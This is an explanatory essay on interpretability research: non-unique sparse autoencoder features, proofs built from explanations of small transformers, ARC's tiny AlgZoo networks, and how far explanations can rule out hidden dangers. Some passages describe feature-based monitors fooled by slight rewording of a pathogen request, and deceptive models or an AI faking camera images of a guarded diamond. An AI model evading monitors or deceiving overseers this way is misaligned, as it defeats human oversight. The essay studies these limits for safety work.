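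Perfect reconstruction wouldn't prove that the features are the right ones. An arrow pointing east is the sum of one pointing north-east and one pointing south-east, but also of many other pairs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this idea to prove that infinitely many SAEs can reconstruct the same simple data perfectly, some of them with almost entirely different features. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. Two common types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the features. Other types did much better on the same data.

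### Turning an explanation into a proof

A proof tests an explanation more strictly, because it must allow for the worst effect of everything the explanation omits. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are only 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, so a computer can run them all and find the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the models.

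The networks work in a simple way. They pay more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy the number that gets the most attention. This explanation shortens the proof in two stages:

1. **Fewer inputs.** Attention takes a weighted average, so if a network is right on certain simple inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also right on mixtures of them. The proof needs roughly 64³ cases instead of 64⁴.
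2. **Worst cases for small numbers.** Numbers well below the largest get little attention, so the proof doesn't check each of them separately. It assumes the worst about what they contribute, and it bounds some parts of the calculation separately instead of in every combination.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on every network. These are the averages for four of them:

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
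|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 10¹⁴) | 99.92% |
| Check only simple inputs | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about small numbers | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder addition of bounds | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in how the proof bounds a sum. Let *y* lie between 0 and 10, and suppose one term is *y* and the other is −*y* plus a small amount that depends on *z*. Minimising the terms separately gives about −10, although the true minimum is close to 0, because it uses *y* = 0 in the first term and *y* = 10 in the second. The ReLU example in the first section has the same error. The better proof moves the second term's average for each *y* into the first term, where it cancels, and takes the worst case only over the small remainder.

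Bounds also tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, even when the proofs were equally long. But separately simplifying each of the four matrices that determine the attention made the bound vacuous, even though the actual combined error was small.

Even the 95.3% bound is far too loose for rare failures. It allows errors on up to one input in 21, while the networks' real error rate is about one in 1,250. To guarantee an error rate of at most one in a million, only the proof that runs the network on every input would be precise enough, and that proof doesn't use the explanation.

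Proofs can also help choose between explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed plausible but incompatible mechanisms. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned the competing explanations and a new one into proofs. The new explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs, and the comparison suggested that the earlier explanations were incomplete.

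Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to derive them automatically from a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but covers many layers with one set of features. Much as in Murray's rounding bound, each layer multiplies the error bound by that layer's Lipschitz constant and adds a new error. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the bounds were vacuous for the whole model but not for some single layers. Loss recovered fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last.

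Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this made the explanation simpler but the reconstruction somewhat less accurate. In the second layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved 63% of the loss recovered by the full reconstruction, up from 10%.

### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has found that even very small networks can be hard to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

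| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

For ARC, explaining a network's performance means producing a mechanistic estimate of it. To decide whether an explanation is complete, ARC adds up how surprising it is, in bits. Finding that a weight is positive when it could equally have been negative counts as one bit, and finding that two numbers agree to within 1 part in 2,048 counts as 11 bits. Any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy is added to the total. The explanation is complete if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network.

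In the 10-parameter network, for example, the inputs fall into six regions. In each region, the difference between the network's two outputs is *a* × (first number) − *b* × (second number), with *a* and *b* positive. The network is always right in four regions. In the other two, *a* and *b* agree to within about 1 part in 2,048, so it errs only when the two numbers are almost equal. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The surprise comes to 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 bits for the four regions where the network is always right, and 22 bits for how closely *a* and *b* match in the other two. The total of 40 bits plausibly equals the amount that training put in.

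In deeper networks, the number of regions grows exponentially, so checking them one by one becomes impractical. The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, and ARC worked out roughly what five of them do. They track the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out one of the recent numbers. This is a sensible way to find the second-largest number, and ARC used it to build by hand a network that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons have too many connections to analyse this way, and ARC couldn't use what it knew to estimate the trained network's accuracy well. ARC says matching the precision of ordinary test runs with the same amount of computation would be "a major research breakthrough", and a chatbot with eight billion parameters is almost 20 million times as large as the 432-parameter network.

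### Finding problems and ruling them out

Researchers disagree about whether such completeness is worth pursuing. Those who take a pragmatic approach want explanations that help with a particular task, such as finding out why a model gave a strange answer. A partial explanation can do this because its users can check it. If a feature suggests that a model is exploiting a flaw in a test, they can change the test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A false lead wastes their time but doesn't cause anyone to approve an unsafe model.

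Shi and colleagues cite case studies on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the researchers judged that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That success rate is useful for finding problems, but it would not help show that the model has none on the other three-quarters of the prompts.

Partial explanations can also perform worse than simpler tools. In comparisons by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), also in the survey, classifiers built on SAE features did worse on average than ordinary statistical classifiers built on the activations, including when data were scarce or labels were wrong. Monitors based on features can also be fragile. Ladner and Althoff give an example in which the features for a request describe culture in the sense of growing a pathogen. After a slight rewording, the features describe workplace culture, and an auditor who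 relied on them would let the request through. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a synonym chosen to do the most damage, the overlap between the 20 strongest SAE features before and after averaged 0.37 for GPT-2 and 0.78 for Gemma 2 2B. The SAE doesn't account for all of this instability, because GPT-2's predicted next word also changed for 21% of such rewordings.

The ambitious approach aims to explain all of a network's behaviour. The best argument for it is that ruling out a problem is a claim about all of that behaviour. A dangerous mechanism needs only a small part of the network, and if a developer trains against the problems researchers find, the problems that remain will tend to be the ones the researchers' explanations miss. ARC argues that researchers have put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex models, and that understanding networks with a few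 hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can fully understand a chatbot.

The two approaches support different claims, so which one to use depends on the decision being made. An explanation that covers a quarter of cases is valuable for deciding what to investigate next. But an explanation that covers 99.9% of cases isn't enough to conclude that a model has no hidden dangerous behaviour unless somebody can also bound what the model could do in the remaining cases, and nobody has such a bound for a whole chatbot.

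### Where an explanation may stop

Even the ambitious approach can't explain everything. When GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama", the full reason involves American history, which is not in the network. A former ARC researcher, whose other objections appear in the previous section, argues that an explanation has to take some such facts as given. But if it can also take as given that "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", it is useless for safety, because a deceptive model would fit that description too. The researcher saw no principled way to decide which facts can be taken as given.

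Explaining too much is also a problem. A model may represent the facts that apples fall and that the moon orbits the earth without representing gravity as the cause of both. A search for the best explanation could use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's laws and never reach the part of the model that matters. When the critic worked there, ARC planned to reward explanations for covering the most important behaviour first, but nobody knew how to define that reward.

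Explanations that refer to goals raise the same difficulty. We can reasonably explain why a shop has food by saying that its employees are competent and want to keep the shelves full. Similarly, if an AI guards a diamond, we could explain why the cameras show the diamond by saying that the AI is competent and wants them to show it. This explanation is equally true of an AI that protects the diamond and one that puts a picture of it in front of the cameras.

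In 2026, a researcher at ARC replied that the centre now requires an explanation to account for all the computation inside the network. The explanation may take only facts about the outside world as given, preferably simple ones. It could assume that "Obama" follows "Barack", because that fact takes up a tiny part of the network's weights, but not that the model always behaves well, because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself. The estimator would deal with unimportant details by computing for longer, so nobody would have to decide in advance which details matter.

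This answer is better than the earlier plan because failure would be easy to see. If ARC can't explain a network that does pure computation, it can't attribute the failure to facts about the world. The answer is less convincing for models that use the internet or work with people, because the explanation must also include learned facts about how those tools and people behave. The researcher concedes that if a model builds another AI, there is no guarantee that the new one will be safe. ARC has not yet tested its method for separating facts from computation. It plans to do so once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, such as the 432-parameter network.
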